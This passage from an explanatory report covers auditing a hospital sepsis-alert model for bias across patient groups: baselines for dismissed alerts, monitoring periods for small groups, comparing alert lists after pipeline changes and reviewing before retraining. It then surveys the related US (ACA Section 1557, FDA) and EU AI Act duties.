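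| Share of alerts that nurses dismiss as "no infection suspected" | Other groups at similar scores | A difference of 10 points |

The baseline has to be measured before launch, because afterwards the model may have affected every group. It should also include groups defined by characteristics other than race and sex. In MIMIC-IV, for instance, *Potential source of bias in AI models* found that patients with private insurance had 7% more repeat lactate tests than others.

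Dismissed alerts matter because dismissing one can stop later alerts. In San Diego, a nurse who chose "no infection suspected" stopped further alerts for that patient for eight hours. If nurses dismissed alerts more often for one group than for others at the same level of risk, patients in that group would spend more hours without alerts.

Small groups need longer monitoring periods. If the unit admits 40 group B patients a month and 60% of them have an early lactate test, chance alone can move the monthly rate by about 15 percentage points either way. Over three months, with 120 patients, this falls to about 9 points either way, so the table uses that figure.

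#### Comparing alert lists after a change

The model may flag different patients after any change to the data pipeline, such as a new way of filling missing values, a vendor's update, a new laboratory analyser or a switch from SOFA to SOFA-2. Before the change goes live, the hospital should run both versions silently on the same patients for a few weeks, set them to the same alert rate and compare the patients they flag by group.

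Suppose the old and new versions of the model each flag 100 patients, and 80 are on both lists. That overlap can look acceptable even when one group has lost a much larger share of its alerts than another. If the old list had 70 patients from group A and 30 from group B, and 12 of the 20 patients who dropped off came from group B, that group lost 40% of its alerts and group A lost 11%. New alerts for other patients in a group may offset some of its losses, so the auditor should count both lost and new alerts in each group and have a clinician read the charts of the septic patients who dropped off.

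#### Reviewing before retraining

A trigger should start a review, not automatic retraining. If testing in group B has fallen because clinicians trust low scores, retraining on recent records will fit the model to the new, worse labels. The reviewers should first find out whether the cause is a data fault, a change in patients, a new protocol or the model's own influence. They should be able to switch the alerts off while they investigate.

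The COMPOSER paper suggests using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate hours to decide when to start a planned update. The hospital could also calculate this share by group and, if it is high in one group, ask why that group has so little data.

### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in healthcare by US hospitals that receive federal health funding. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services published a final rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include sepsis alerts. From 1 May 2025, the rule also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

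This duty is poorly suited to bias from missing data. It clearly covers a sepsis model with columns for age and sex, but it may not cover one that uses only laboratory results and missingness indicators, even though such a model can still underestimate risk in an undertested group. The general ban covers both models. Hospitals seem to have needed regulatory pressure. Tradeoffs cites interviews at 13 academic medical centres, only four of which considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms.

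The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical software, and its September 2022 guidance treats AI tools that warn of sepsis as medical devices. In April 2024 it authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, but only for patients whom clinicians already suspect of having the condition.

Tradeoffs reported in 2023 that hospitals were using algorithms the FDA had never reviewed, and that two 2021 investigations had found the agency inconsistent in asking for data on race. A hospital buying a sepsis model should ask the maker for the model's sensitivity and its share of withheld scores in each group, whether or not the FDA has authorised the product.

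The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk, which probably includes most sepsis alert software. Makers of these systems must examine their training data for bias and monitor the product after sale, and hospitals must assign trained people to oversee its use. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.
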